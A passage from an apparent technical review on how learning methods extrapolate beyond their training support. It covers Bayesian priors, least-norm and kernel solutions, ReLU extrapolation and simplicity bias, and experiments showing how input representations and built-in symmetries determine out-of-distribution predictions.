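Real datasets often lack this coverage. Lawrence and colleagues measure the gap by training a classifier to distinguish a dataset's inputs from randomly transformed copies. If every pose is equally common, the classifier's best possible accuracy is 50%. If each object appears in only one of four quarter-turned poses, the best possible accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the image unchanged. Several standard collections of molecules and three-dimensional shapes were far from uniform under rotation. The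 measure uses only the inputs, so it indicates how much the data could reveal about a symmetry, but not whether the symmetry holds.

The case for an extrinsic symmetry has to come from outside the dataset. For molecules the case is strong, because the choice of coordinate axes is arbitrary and cannot affect the energy, even if every molecule in the dataset has the same pose. For cases without such an argument, Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, propose a general rule: assume invariance under every group on a given list unless the training data contradict it. They justify the rule by assuming that people who collect data vary the things that matter, so a collection of only upright pictures suggests that orientation does not affect the label.

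The rule is reliable only if that assumption holds. If all the training inputs are above 0 and y = x on them, the data are consistent with invariance under x → −x, so the rule selects the even function and predicts 2 at x = −2. If the intended function is odd, this prediction is wrong by 4, and more data from above 0 would not correct it.

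## Theory of what learning algorithms do where data are absent

Mouli and Ribeiro's rule fills in values that the training data do not determine. Ordinary training does too, usually without a stated rule. A trained network gives an output for every input, including inputs unlike any of its training examples. If neither the data nor the designer's assumptions determine that output, the learning method's inductive bias does.

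### Prior odds

In Bayesian learning the bias is explicit, because the analyst gives each candidate function a probability before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then compares two candidates f and g:

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = [P(data | f) / P(data | g)] × [P(f) / P(g)].

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better f predicted the data than g did. If f and g agree on the support, every sample has the same probability under both, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the data do not change the odds.

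In the earlier example, every input is above 0 and y = x. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 3% for the odd function x, 1% for the even function |x|, and 96% for functions that the data then rule out. After seeing the data, the analyst gives the odd function 75% and the even one 25%. Both probabilities have risen 25-fold, but the odds are still 3 to 1, and a million more examples from above 0 would not change them. The average prediction at x = −2 is 0.75·(−2) + 0.25·2 = −1, a value that neither function gives there.

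Data on the support can still indirectly change beliefs about the function off the support. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) separates the parameters that the data determine from those that they do not, and points out that no dataset changes the distribution of the second kind given the first. Suppose the slope of f is equally likely to be 1 or 2 on the support, and the analyst is 80% sure that the slope off the support is the same. Once the data show a slope of 1 on the support, the probability of a slope of 1 off it rises from 50% to 80%. More data from the support cannot raise it further, because the 80% came from the prior.

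### Least-norm solutions

Suppose a linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on inputs with x₁ = x₂ and outputs y = x₁. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. The prediction at (1, 0) is w₁, which can be any number. A common choice is the least-norm solution, the weights with the smallest sum of squares. These are 0.5 and 0.5, so the prediction at (1, 0) is 0.5.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the same solution when the weights start at (0, 0), although its objective does not include the norm. It changes the weights in small steps, each proportional to a training input. Every training input here has the form (t, t), so both weights always change by the same amount. If they start at (0, 0), they stay equal and end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (3, 0), they keep their difference of 3 and end at (2, −1), which gives a prediction of 2 at (1, 0).

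The least-norm solution also depends on the units. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are lengths in centimetres and someone records the second in millimetres, so that its numbers are ten times larger. The training inputs are now (t, 10t), and the weights must satisfy w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. The least-norm weights are 1/101 and 10/101, which predict about 0.01 at (1, 0). Converting the first length instead gives 0.99. All three choices of units allow a perfect fit to the training data. Scaling both features to the same variance would restore 0.5, but the data do not require that convention either. In a trained network, the learned features affect the solution as the units do here, as later experiments show.

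In a Bayesian analysis of the same data, suppose each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The data fix w₁ + w₂, but w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution, so the prediction at (1, 0) has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, however many examples there are. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) proves a general version for the first layer of a neural network. If some weighted sum of the input features is constant throughout the training data, the matching combination of weights keeps its prior distribution. The most probable setting of the weights makes that combination zero.

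Averaging over all the probable weights gives the same prediction as using the most probable ones in a linear model, but not in a neural network. The corner pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are always black, stored as 0. Consider a neuron that outputs max(0, w·x), where x is the brightness of a corner pixel and w has a standard normal prior. Since x is always 0 in training, the data leave the distribution of w unchanged. If a damaged test image has x = 1, the average output is 0.4, whereas the most probable weight, w = 0, gives 0. Noise in the corners therefore disturbs the averaged network but not the network that uses the most probable weights.

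Izmailov and colleagues report that on heavily pixelated photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, the averaged network was 44% accurate, while the network with the most probable weights was 69% accurate. On undamaged test images, the averaged network was more accurate by over five percentage points, so validation on held-out undamaged images would have chosen the network that did worse on the pixelated ones.

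### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Here its mean is 0 everywhere, and its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. After one noise-free observation f(1) = 1, the mean prediction at x is k(x, 1)/k(1, 1).

The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly functions vary. With ℓ = 1, the prediction at x = 4, three length scales from the observation, is e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. The standard deviation is almost exactly its prior value of 1, so the observation has practically no effect there. The linear kernel xx′ allows only straight lines through the origin, so it predicts 4 at x = 4 with no uncertainty.

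Further observations may delay the first process's return to its prior mean but would not prevent it. Functions drawn from a squared-exponential kernel are analytic, so their values on an interval determine them everywhere, but analytic continuation is too unstable to help far from the data.

In *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, Wilson and Adams (2013) fitted five kernels to 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii and predicted the next 301 months. The predictions were nearly identical over the training months but diverged afterwards. Only their own kernel predicted accurately. It is a sum of cosine waves that fade with distance, and the method estimates their frequencies from the data. It captured the yearly cycle, and its 95% range contained the readings for 25 years.

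The cycle is visible in the first 200 months, so the data did contribute here. Its continuation is an assumption, because all the kernels in the class are stationary, meaning the covariance depends only on the distance between two inputs. Wilson and Adams observe that if every possible kernel were equally probable, a single series would give essentially no information about the right one.

The example is relevant to neural networks because very wide ones behave like Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel. Perin and Deny build their theory on this known result.

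### Networks and trees

Most neurons in modern networks use an activation function such as the ReLU, which turns a number z into max(0, z). The small network max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − 1) exactly fits three examples of y = t², at t = 0, 1 and 2. Beyond t = 1 it is the straight line 3t − 2, so it gives 28 at t = 10, where the true value is 100. A larger network could follow the curve closely up to t = 2, but if it then continued along the final slope of about 4, it would give only about 36 at t = 10.

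The same happens with many inputs. Along a ray from the origin, the input to each neuron in a single hidden layer is a linear function of distance, so the neuron switches on or off at most once. After the last switch the network is exactly linear. An infinitely wide network may have no last switch. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu and colleagues analyse this case for networks with two layers of weights in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. They prove that along every ray, the change in output over a fixed step approaches a constant, and that the difference from this constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their tests on trained networks, straight lines fitted to the predictions along such rays accounted for more than 99% of the variation (R² above 0.99).

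Xu and colleagues also prove when this behaviour gives the right answer. If the intended function is linear and the support includes inputs in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the intended function everywhere as the number of examples grows. With one input, "every direction" means both sides of zero, so enough examples between −1 and 1 lead to correct predictions even at a million. Data with x₁ = x₂ do not meet the condition because they cover only one diagonal.

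If a classifier's score in favour of one class increases linearly along a ray, the probability it assigns to that class approaches 100%, even for inputs that resemble nothing in training. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) credits this result to Hein and colleagues. It also separates two explanations of linear extrapolation. The structure of a ReLU network limits which functions it can represent far from the data, while the neural tangent kernel describes which of those functions gradient descent reaches.

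The GELU, a newer, smoothed version of the ReLU, is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. A GELU network need not behave like a single neuron, because its neurons can face opposite ways. *Exactness at Inference* measures a GELU network that diverges for both large positive and large negative inputs.

*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) shows that the same kind of infinitely wide network extrapolates along a quadratic instead of a line when the test inputs are very near the origin and the training data lie elsewhere. The result depends on where the origin is, because shifting all the inputs by the same amount changes the kernel. A network that receives temperatures in Celsius can therefore extrapolate differently from one that receives the same temperatures in kelvin.

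A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average output of the training examples in each box. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so ensembles of trees extrapolate as constants, as Pfister and Bühlmann note. Given the three examples of t², a tree with a separate box for each predicts 4 at t = 10. A squared-exponential Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 predicts 0, the small ReLU network predicts 28, and a fitted quadratic predicts 100, though all four have zero training error.

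### A preference for simple functions

Most people shown those three points would probably choose t². Many researchers hold that learning algorithms, and deep networks in particular, are also biased towards simple functions, and that this bias makes them generalise. They start from a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes in detail. Standard image networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks generalised well when trained on the real labels. Their function class was evidently large enough to fit any labels, so something else had to select the functions that generalise.

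One theory is that, where data are absent, learning algorithms favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Mingard and colleagues (2025) drew the weights of a ReLU network at random and recorded how often each function of yes-or-no inputs appeared. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its length after compression by a standard algorithm, so a function that needs ten more bits is about a thousand times less probable.

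On this argument, if functions in the world also tend to be simple, this prior will usually select the intended function, both on and off the support. But simplicity depends on the representation. The least-norm weights, for example, changed when the units went from centimetres to millimetres. Goodman's emeralds are a verbal example of the same problem. An object is "bleen" if it is blue and someone has observed it before now, or if it is green and nobody has. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the complicated term, because its definition has to mention the date.

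Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the new accounts draw their credibility from an older theory that works differently. Classical learning theory connects generalisation to the capacity of a whole function class, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. A small class of complicated functions therefore has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of individual functions, so anyone claiming that low-norm solutions are good has to specify the parametrisation in which the norm is low. The classical guarantee also does not apply off the support, because it assumes that new examples come from the training distribution.

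The usual defence is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another using a translator of fixed length, so a function's complexities in the two languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the function. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction*, a chapter on the best-known theory of prediction by program length, that the difference for a given object can still be arbitrarily large, depending on which languages are chosen.

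Suppose f takes 100 bits in one language and g takes 130, so the prior favours f by 2³⁰, or about a billion, to one. In another language, g is a built-in command of 5 bits and f takes 110, so the prior favours g by 2¹⁰⁵ to one. If two hypotheses make different predictions on the support, enough evidence eventually outweighs such a constant. If f and g agree on the support, the likelihood ratio remains 1, so their relative probability always depends on the choice of language.

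Defenders can reply that nobody programs in a language with g built in, and that mostly the same things are simple in the languages people do use. This is a fair point against "grue", but it helps less in choosing between the odd and even extensions of y = x, because both are short in any ordinary language.

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the true model is the simplest of all the models that fit the training distribution perfectly, according to a complexity measure R fixed in advance. The learner minimises the average loss plus a small multiple of R, so it rejects models that fit the data badly and favours the simplest of the rest. If the true model is simpler than every other perfectly fitting model by a fixed margin, the excess error on new inputs shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training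 examples, even when those inputs lie outside the support.

Ge and colleagues motivate the assumption with an image generator trained on pictures of circles that vary in background, colour and size. Each attribute has two values, giving eight combinations. The generator was trained on 50,000 pictures of each of four combinations and then produced correct pictures of the other four. In a simplified version, they trained a small network to return its input of three numbers, using examples near the matching four corners of a cube. The network was also right at the other four corners. They then trained about a hundred networks to be right at the first four corners but wrong at the others. These networks consistently had a larger sum of squared weights than the original.

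The experiment shows that a preference for small weights can select the intended function. But the intended function was linear apart from a constant, and four corners of a cube that do not lie in one plane are exactly enough to determine such a function. If the designer had wanted an interaction, like the extra yield from irrigation and fertilizer together, the simplest network would have been wrong. Under the theorem, recovering the true model depends on whether R ranks it first, which data from the support cannot determine.

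*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the usual weight norm is already a strong prior for functions with short programs. This connects weight norm and program length, two measures of simplicity that had seemed separate, and makes the norm look less arbitrary. Both measures still depend on a choice of representation.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a theory of when a network gives up a simple rule for a complex one. It compares learning with sending the labels as a compressed message, which must describe the rule and correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of examples, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter message after about 1,700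 examples. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks changed which features they used as the amount of data changed, in the order the theory predicts.

If the shortcut is never wrong on the support, it needs no corrections and still takes fewer bits to describe than the intended rule at every sample size. This restates the prior-odds formula in terms of description length. The network that sorted stars from moons by position may be an example, since position is arguably simpler than shape, and a preference for simplicity would then favour the wrong rule.

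Researchers can also measure how well a preference for simple functions suits a task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for the best activation function for each of more than 20 datasets, because earlier evidence indicated that ReLUs are largely responsible for this preference. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples. For image classification, the search found activation functions very similar to the ReLU and GELU, and accuracy improved little. For tabular data, numerical prediction and some arithmetic-like tasks, the best activation functions led networks to learn more complex functions and perform better.

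On the same digit images, ReLUs were close to the best activation when a network had to choose one of ten classes, but more irregular activations did clearly better when it had to output the digit as a number. Teney and colleagues chose the difficult domains because they expected the simplicity bias to do badly there, so their results do not show how often it fails in general. The results are still evidence against the idea that one preference for simplicity suits every task. The search also compares activations on labelled validation examples, which a designer usually lacks for inputs off the support.

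## Experiments with known ground truth

An experimenter who chooses the intended function knows the right answer for every input, including inputs off the support. Aguilar and colleagues use this in a series of experiments that keep the data the same but change the form in which a learning method receives its inputs. They describe a designer's assumptions as three choices: a feature map that converts the inputs, a label map that converts the outputs, and a model class, which is the set of functions that training may fit between the two.

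### A sine wave or a polynomial

The first experiment trained two networks of the same design on 128 noise-free values of sin x, with x between −π and π. One network received x and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Error is reported as the average absolute error divided by the average absolute true value, so a predictor that always outputs zero scores 100%. Both networks had an error of 0.3% inside the training window. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the network that received x and 0.3% for the other.

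The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle. An input of 7 gives the same point as 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72, which lies inside the window. Every test input therefore maps to a point that the training data cover, and the second network only has to interpolate. The orbit lemma also applies because any function of the pair repeats every 2π, so the data determine the function everywhere.

The sine's ninth-degree Taylor polynomial almost matches the sine inside the window. If that polynomial had been the intended function, the second network's predictions beyond π would have been wrong by 99.8%. Sparse regression fits a formula with few terms from a fixed list. When the list contains powers of x, it recovers the polynomial exactly from polynomial data, but from sine data it gives a polynomial that misses the sine by more than 9,999%.

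The paper's bound on telling two functions apart does not apply here, because there is no noise to hide the difference. But the network with raw inputs was not given the two formulas to compare. Whether it was trained on the sine or the polynomial, its error against both was at least 100% beyond π, because its curve eventually levels off. So for this pair of functions, the experiment is evidence more about inductive bias than about a shortage of information.

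### The right inputs also need the right method

The second experiment compares x² with 4^(x−1). They are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.25 in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues drew 150 training examples with x between 1 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and tested between 2 and 10.

The logarithm of x² is a straight line in log x, and the logarithm of 4^(x−1) is a straight line in x. Linear regression on the logarithm, with the matching choice of log x or x as input, had an error of 3.2% on the power law and 12.8% on the exponential. With the other choice, the errors were above 9,999% on the power law and 99.8% on the exponential. The fits inside the window differed slightly, with errors of about 1% for the right choice and 3% for the wrong one. For these numbers, the bound again allows a test to succeed with probability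 Φ(5.7), which is almost 1.

A neural network trained to predict log y from log x had an error of 83.3% on the power law. Unlike the circle, the logarithm does not bring test inputs back into the training range. It moves the training range to 0–0.69 and the test inputs to 0.69–2.30, so the method still has to extrapolate, and only a method that continues in a straight line does so correctly.

The same thing happens with real data on planets outside the solar system. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the star divided by the star's mass. The logarithm of the period is therefore 1.5 times the logarithm of the distance, minus 0.5 times the logarithm of the mass, plus a constant. The training set had 1,881 planets within half the Earth-Sun distance of their stars, and the test set had 481 planets farther out.

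| Inputs | Method | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Linear regression | 26.0% | 63.1% |
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Their logarithms | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Their logarithms | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Their logarithms | Sparse regression | 3.9% | 2.1% |

Aguilar and colleagues summarise this experiment as 2.1% error against 79.0%, but those two results differ in both inputs and method. Using logarithms reduces the network's error only from 79.0% to 60.9%. Linear regression on the logarithms does far better and recovers exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. A simulated chemical reaction, whose rate depends on the product of two concentrations, gave a similar result. With that product among the inputs, linear regression had no error outside the training range, while a network had 16.9% error,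 down from 24.4% on the raw concentrations.

Linear regression can do worse than a network given the same inputs. The function sin x·cos 2x contains a sin 3x term, which no weighted sum of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x can produce. With those four inputs, linear regression had an error of about 82% beyond the training window, while a network had an error of 2.5%. The network succeeds because it can combine the four inputs nonlinearly, and beyond the window those inputs repeat values covered in training.

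### Genomes, tumours and positions in a sequence

In the next two experiments, the intended function is defined by labels on real data rather than by a formula. In the first, Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict whether a stretch of 300 DNA letters comes from a region that codes for a protein. They trained the models on yeast and tested them on five other organisms. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

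Two standard versions had AUCs of 0.445 and 0.459 on the tuberculosis bacterium, worse than chance. Two other versions used features taken from the genetic code. Coding DNA has a pattern that repeats every three letters, because three letters specify one amino acid. With that feature, the AUC on the five organisms ranged from 0.718 to 0.917. Adding the mix of amino acids and counts of the "stop" triplets, which are rare inside genes, raised the range to 0.750 to 0.960. The AUC on yeast also rose, from at most 0.776 to 0.962, so ordinary validation on yeast would have chosen these features. This makes the experiment a weaker illustration of functions that fit equally well.

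An image network learned to recognise tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides from three hospitals. Its AUC, averaged over five training runs, was 0.998 on new patches from those hospitals but 0.754 on patches from another hospital. Laboratories stain slides with dyes, and the colours vary between laboratories. Stain normalisation uses a physical model of how dyes absorb light to redraw every patch in the colours of one reference patch from the training set. It raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984.

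The region of average colour that held 95% of the training patches contained 29% of the new hospital's patches before normalisation and 95% afterwards. The physical model was not essential, since rescaling each patch's colour channels to a standard mean and spread gave an AUC of 0.987. Applying one fixed random recolouring to all patches gave 0.631, so the benefit comes from adjusting each patch separately. On the three training hospitals, the raw images had the highest AUC of all, about 0.002 above the normalised ones, so held-out validation would have ranked them first.

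In the last experiment of this group, the correct label depends only on position. Aguilar and colleagues gave networks sequences of random symbols whose correct labels repeat with period P. They trained the networks on the first 4P positions and tested them on the next 2P. They used four periods and three architectures. One was the transformer, which needs a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each item's place in the sequence. The other two were the state-space models Mamba and S4D, which carry a running memory along the sequence.

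An encoding that places each position on a circle with period P gave errors of at most 0.2% beyond the training length in all three architectures. The standard sinusoidal encoding had no training error, but its error beyond the training length was 98–99%, about the same as guessing among the 256 labels. Its sine waves have periods other than P, so new positions get combinations of values that did not occur in training.

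In other runs, the network could adjust the frequencies of its waves during training. This allowed it to represent the right solution, but it rarely found it. The average error beyond the training length ranged from 5.5% to 99.6%. The one exception was S4D with no added encoding and a small memory, which had zero error at a period of 512, both within and beyond the training length. With larger memories it failed. An architecture can evidently supply the right continuation by itself, though here it did so for only one memory size.

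### Pretrained models with frozen weights

The same change of inputs also affects models that were never trained on the task. TabPFN, a network pretrained on many other datasets, takes a small table of labelled examples and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Google's TimesFM does something similar for time series, forecasting the next values from past ones.

On the sine data, TabPFN's error beyond the window was 226.2% with the column x and 0.1% with the columns sin x and cos x. On the planet data, Aguilar and colleagues gave it the distance and mass in four ways, taking the logarithm of neither, either or both. Its error on near planets was 4.3% or 4.4% in all four cases, but its errors on far planets differed by a factor of more than 300. They were 70.3% with no logarithms, 20.8% with the logarithm of distance only, 7,188% with the logarithm of mass only, and 27.6%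 with both. The form with both logarithms, which matches Kepler's law, had the second-lowest error.

TimesFM depends less on extra inputs to forecast the sine. It forecast the next cycle from one full cycle with an error of 8.9%, which fell to 1.0% when it also received sin x and cos x. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it noise-free values of the Taylor polynomial instead of the sine, its forecast differed from the sine by 9.5% and from the polynomial by 99.8%. This bias towards repeating the cycle must come from the model's design or its pretraining, since the experiment changes no weights. The bias probably suits most time series, because few measured quantities follow a ninth-degree polynomial.

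In an independent test, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, ran a later version of TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2 on synthetic series with known rules. Both models preserved trends and sine waves within a range of settings. Both failed abruptly on a series whose slope reverses at fixed intervals, and TimesFM also failed on one that builds up to a threshold and then resets. Jander and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data may explain these results.

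The model's design also matters. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) finds that Chronos-Bolt preserves repeating patterns better than TimesFM. This helps when a complicated pattern occurs twice but hurts on a signal that alternates between a steady sine and a growing one, which TimesFM forecast more accurately.

Time-series foundation models often forecast exponential growth poorly. In Aguilar and colleagues' second experiment, TimesFM's error on the exponential was 100% when given only the raw series. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto underestimate exponential growth and pull their forecasts towards the historical average. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) quotes the developers of the original Chronos, who found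 that it forecast linear trends accurately but had difficulty with exponential ones.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then fine-tuned Chronos-2 by continuing its training on new data. Training on exponential series cut the main error measures on such series by more than half, so the model's design does not rule out exponential forecasts. Training on all 28 kinds of series in their test suite brought only small gains, and the model improved on some kinds at the expense of others. The researchers suspect a limit in the architecture, but say that longer or different fine-tuning might help.

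### A test with known programs

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent counterpart to these experiments. The researchers turned 100 school-level word problems and 14 competition problems into programs, then ran each program on 2,048 sets of inputs to produce a table of exactly known answers. They sorted a sample of 128 rows by output, trained on the lowest 102 and tested on the highest 26. In most test rows, every input was within its training range. But the output depends only on the inputs, so a row with a larger output than any in training must contain a combination of inputs that the training rows could not include.

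On the school-level problems, a recent version of TabPFN explained 99.9% of the variation in the typical table when the test rows were chosen at random, and 76% when they were the highest rows. Its rounded answers were exactly right for 39.5% of the random rows and 7.8% of the highest ones. With 2,048 rows instead of 128, the share of exactly right answers rose by 22.5 percentage points on the random rows but by only 0.4 on the highest ones.

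Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the numbers, got every test answer right in 72 of the 100 school-level tables. Simpler methods succeeded when their form matched the rule. A quadratic fit was always right on the 19 quadratic rules and right 9% of the time on the 11 rules that multiply or divide their inputs. A straight-line fit to logarithms was always right on those 11 and right 2% of the time on the quadratic ones. These results partly follow from how Cheng and colleagues classified the rules, which was by the simplest formula that reproduced each full table. Still, each method had to find its formula from the 102 lowest rows.

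Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table contains the needed information and that TabPFN fails because of its inductive bias. That is true if one expects a short formula. Symbolic regression succeeds because its bias toward short formulas suits school arithmetic. That bias suited the competition problems much less, and no method exceeded about 18% on the highest rows there.

They also gave the tables as text to GPT-OSS-120B, a language model, which answered 39.2% of the highest rows correctly. Its results were nearly all or nothing: it got every answer right in 32 tables and none right in 49. When it found a table's rule, it could apply that rule anywhere. The comparison with symbolic regression is not quite equal because the language model also saw the column names.

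Models fail less severely on real tables with milder changes. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. The test data came from a different population, such as voters in the southern United States after training on the other regions. Accuracy, again measured by AUC, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and models that did better on familiar data tended to do better on the new population. In the planet data, by contrast, models with equal scores inside the window had very different errors outside it. The results probably differ because most southern voters resemble some voter elsewhere, so the change affects how common each kind of input is more than it moves inputs off the support.

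### Validation just beyond the boundary

A few labelled examples from outside the training window may rank candidates that validation inside it cannot. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on the sine function, with 200 slightly noisy examples from a smaller training window, −π to 0. They compared four linear regressions: one on (sin x, cos x), one on x alone, one on powers of x up to the seventh, and one on powers up to the ninth.

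Five-fold cross-validation fits each candidate on four fifths of the training data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been used for scoring. It picked the sine and cosine in 81.3% of 300 trials and one of the two polynomials in the rest. Near-boundary validation fits on the same training data but scores each candidate on 100 additional examples between 0 and π. It picked the sine and cosine in every trial.

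That perfect score came from a validation strip as wide as the training window. Aguilar and colleagues also tried narrower strips. A strip 20% as wide as the window gave the right answer about 99% of the time. At 5%, accuracy was 90% with 100 examples and 77% with ten, which is worse than cross-validation. At 1.3%, accuracy was at most 72% for every number of examples tested.

The width matters less than the signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is the typical difference between the leading candidates on the strip, divided by the noise and multiplied by the square root of the number of examples. Across 144 combinations of width, number of examples and noise, the practical method beat cross-validation in all 71 with a ratio of at least 6, but in only 4 of the other 73. An ideal test between two known functions would match cross-validation's 81.3% at a ratio of 1.8. The practical method needs a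 higher ratio because it has to fit four candidates first.

Validating on examples near the boundary is useful where someone can collect them, but it works by enlarging the support, so the choice remains untested beyond the strip those examples cover. The right answer was also among the four options the method chose from.

A second tool from the same paper fits a sparse formula to each representation and measures the formula's error beyond the window. Across 35 pairs of function and representation, this error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with whether the representation was wrong. Like the first tool, this one needs labels from beyond the window, and it could not rank the candidates when none of them allowed an exact formula.

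### When the representation is only partly right

Aguilar and colleagues also tested when a correct representation stops being enough. Their inputs were several angles, each represented by its sine and cosine, and the test angles were of the same kind but shifted by a full turn. When the function was the product of four angles' sines, a network trained on 81 examples did worse than a constant prediction. With 256 examples it explained 66% of the variation, and with 625, 99%.

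The scores were nearly the same inside and outside the window, as the built-in periodicity implies. So the representation had turned extrapolation into interpolation, but the number of examples needed to interpolate grows quickly with the number of inputs. Four angles needed about five examples per angle, or 5⁴ = 625 in total. At the same rate, eight angles would need 390,625. Noise also limited accuracy in a similar test with 4,096 examples. The right representation had the lowest error at every noise level, but once the noise reached 0.3, even it did worse than a constant prediction.

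With two angles, a representation whose frequency was 10% too low extrapolated better than raw inputs but much worse than one with the right frequency. The typical error beyond the window was 0.258 with the wrong frequency, 0.008 with the right one, and 0.554 with raw inputs. Inside the window, the error was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the right one, so validation there gave no reason to prefer the right one.

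With four angles, representing only some of them by their sine and cosine gave larger errors outside the window than using all four raw angles. The error there was 0.353 with four raw inputs, between 0.503 and 0.599 when one, two or three angles were represented by their sine and cosine, and 0.009 when all four were. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the function, which multiplies the angles' sines together, so that an error in one angle spoils the contribution of the others. A constant prediction would have had an error of 0.246, lower than the error with the raw inputs or any of the partial representations. Inside the window, none of these networks had an error above 0.019.

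## Experiments on built-in and learned symmetry

The network that extrapolated the sine wave received inputs that already repeated every 2π. Designers often train an ordinary network without such built-in symmetry and hope that it will learn the symmetry from the examples. If it does, it should also respect the symmetry on inputs that the training distribution never produces.

### A digit with one pose missing

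Perin and Deny tested this on the MNIST digits. They rotated every image through N equally spaced angles, so with N = 8 each digit appears at 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. They then set aside the upright images of one class, say the 5s, as a separate test set. They trained on a random 90% of the remaining images and used the other 10% as an ordinary test set. With N = 8, the training set therefore contained nine digits in all eight poses and the 5s in seven. By the orbit lemma, any rotation-invariant function that labels the tilted 5s correctly also labels the upright ones correctly.

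Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class. All three networks did about as well on the ordinary test set as in training, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so Perin and Deny continued for more than 1,000 passes through the data, but accuracy on the missing pose did not improve. It rose gradually in all three networks when the experiment used more angles.

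Their explanation treats the network as regression with a fixed kernel, which measures how similar two images are to the network. Take one image of each of two digits, with labels +1 and −1, and all their rotations. Arrange these images in a ring in which the two digits alternate, and suppose that similarity depends only on the number of steps between two images. Let K be the matrix of similarities and y the list of labels. If we leave out image i and predict its label from the others, the error is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, a standard formula for kernel regression. Because the labels alternate, y is an eigenvector of K, the one with the highest frequency around the ring. If λ is its eigenvalue, the numerator has size 1/λ. The denominator is the average of the inverses of all the eigenvalues. The size of the error is therefore

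(1/λ) / (average inverse eigenvalue),

and the predicted label has the right sign if this is below 1.

With two poses per digit, the ring has four images. Each image has two neighbours from the other digit, and its upside-down copy sits opposite. Suppose an image has similarity 1 to itself and 0.3 to its upside-down copy. If its similarity to each image of the other digit is 0.5, the error is 2.0, so the network predicts −1.0 where the label is +1. If that similarity is 0.1, the error is 0.82 and the prediction of 0.18 has the right sign. The symmetry is the same in both cases, but the network gets the label right only when the other digit looks different enough. Pixel similarity is often a poor guide here, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

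More angles help because they bring the neighbouring poses closer. With 8 angles the nearest tilted 5 is 45 degrees away, and with 36 it is 10 degrees away, so the network can interpolate. On this account, the network never learns that rotating a digit does not change its label. The nine complete digits do not teach it this, because training does not change the kernel.

Perin and Deny also examined shifted digits. A convolutional network that averages over all positions in its last step is invariant to shifts, and its error on the missing position was zero to numerical precision. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer generalised poorly, although its convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts. The final output itself has to be invariant to guarantee the right label in an unseen position.

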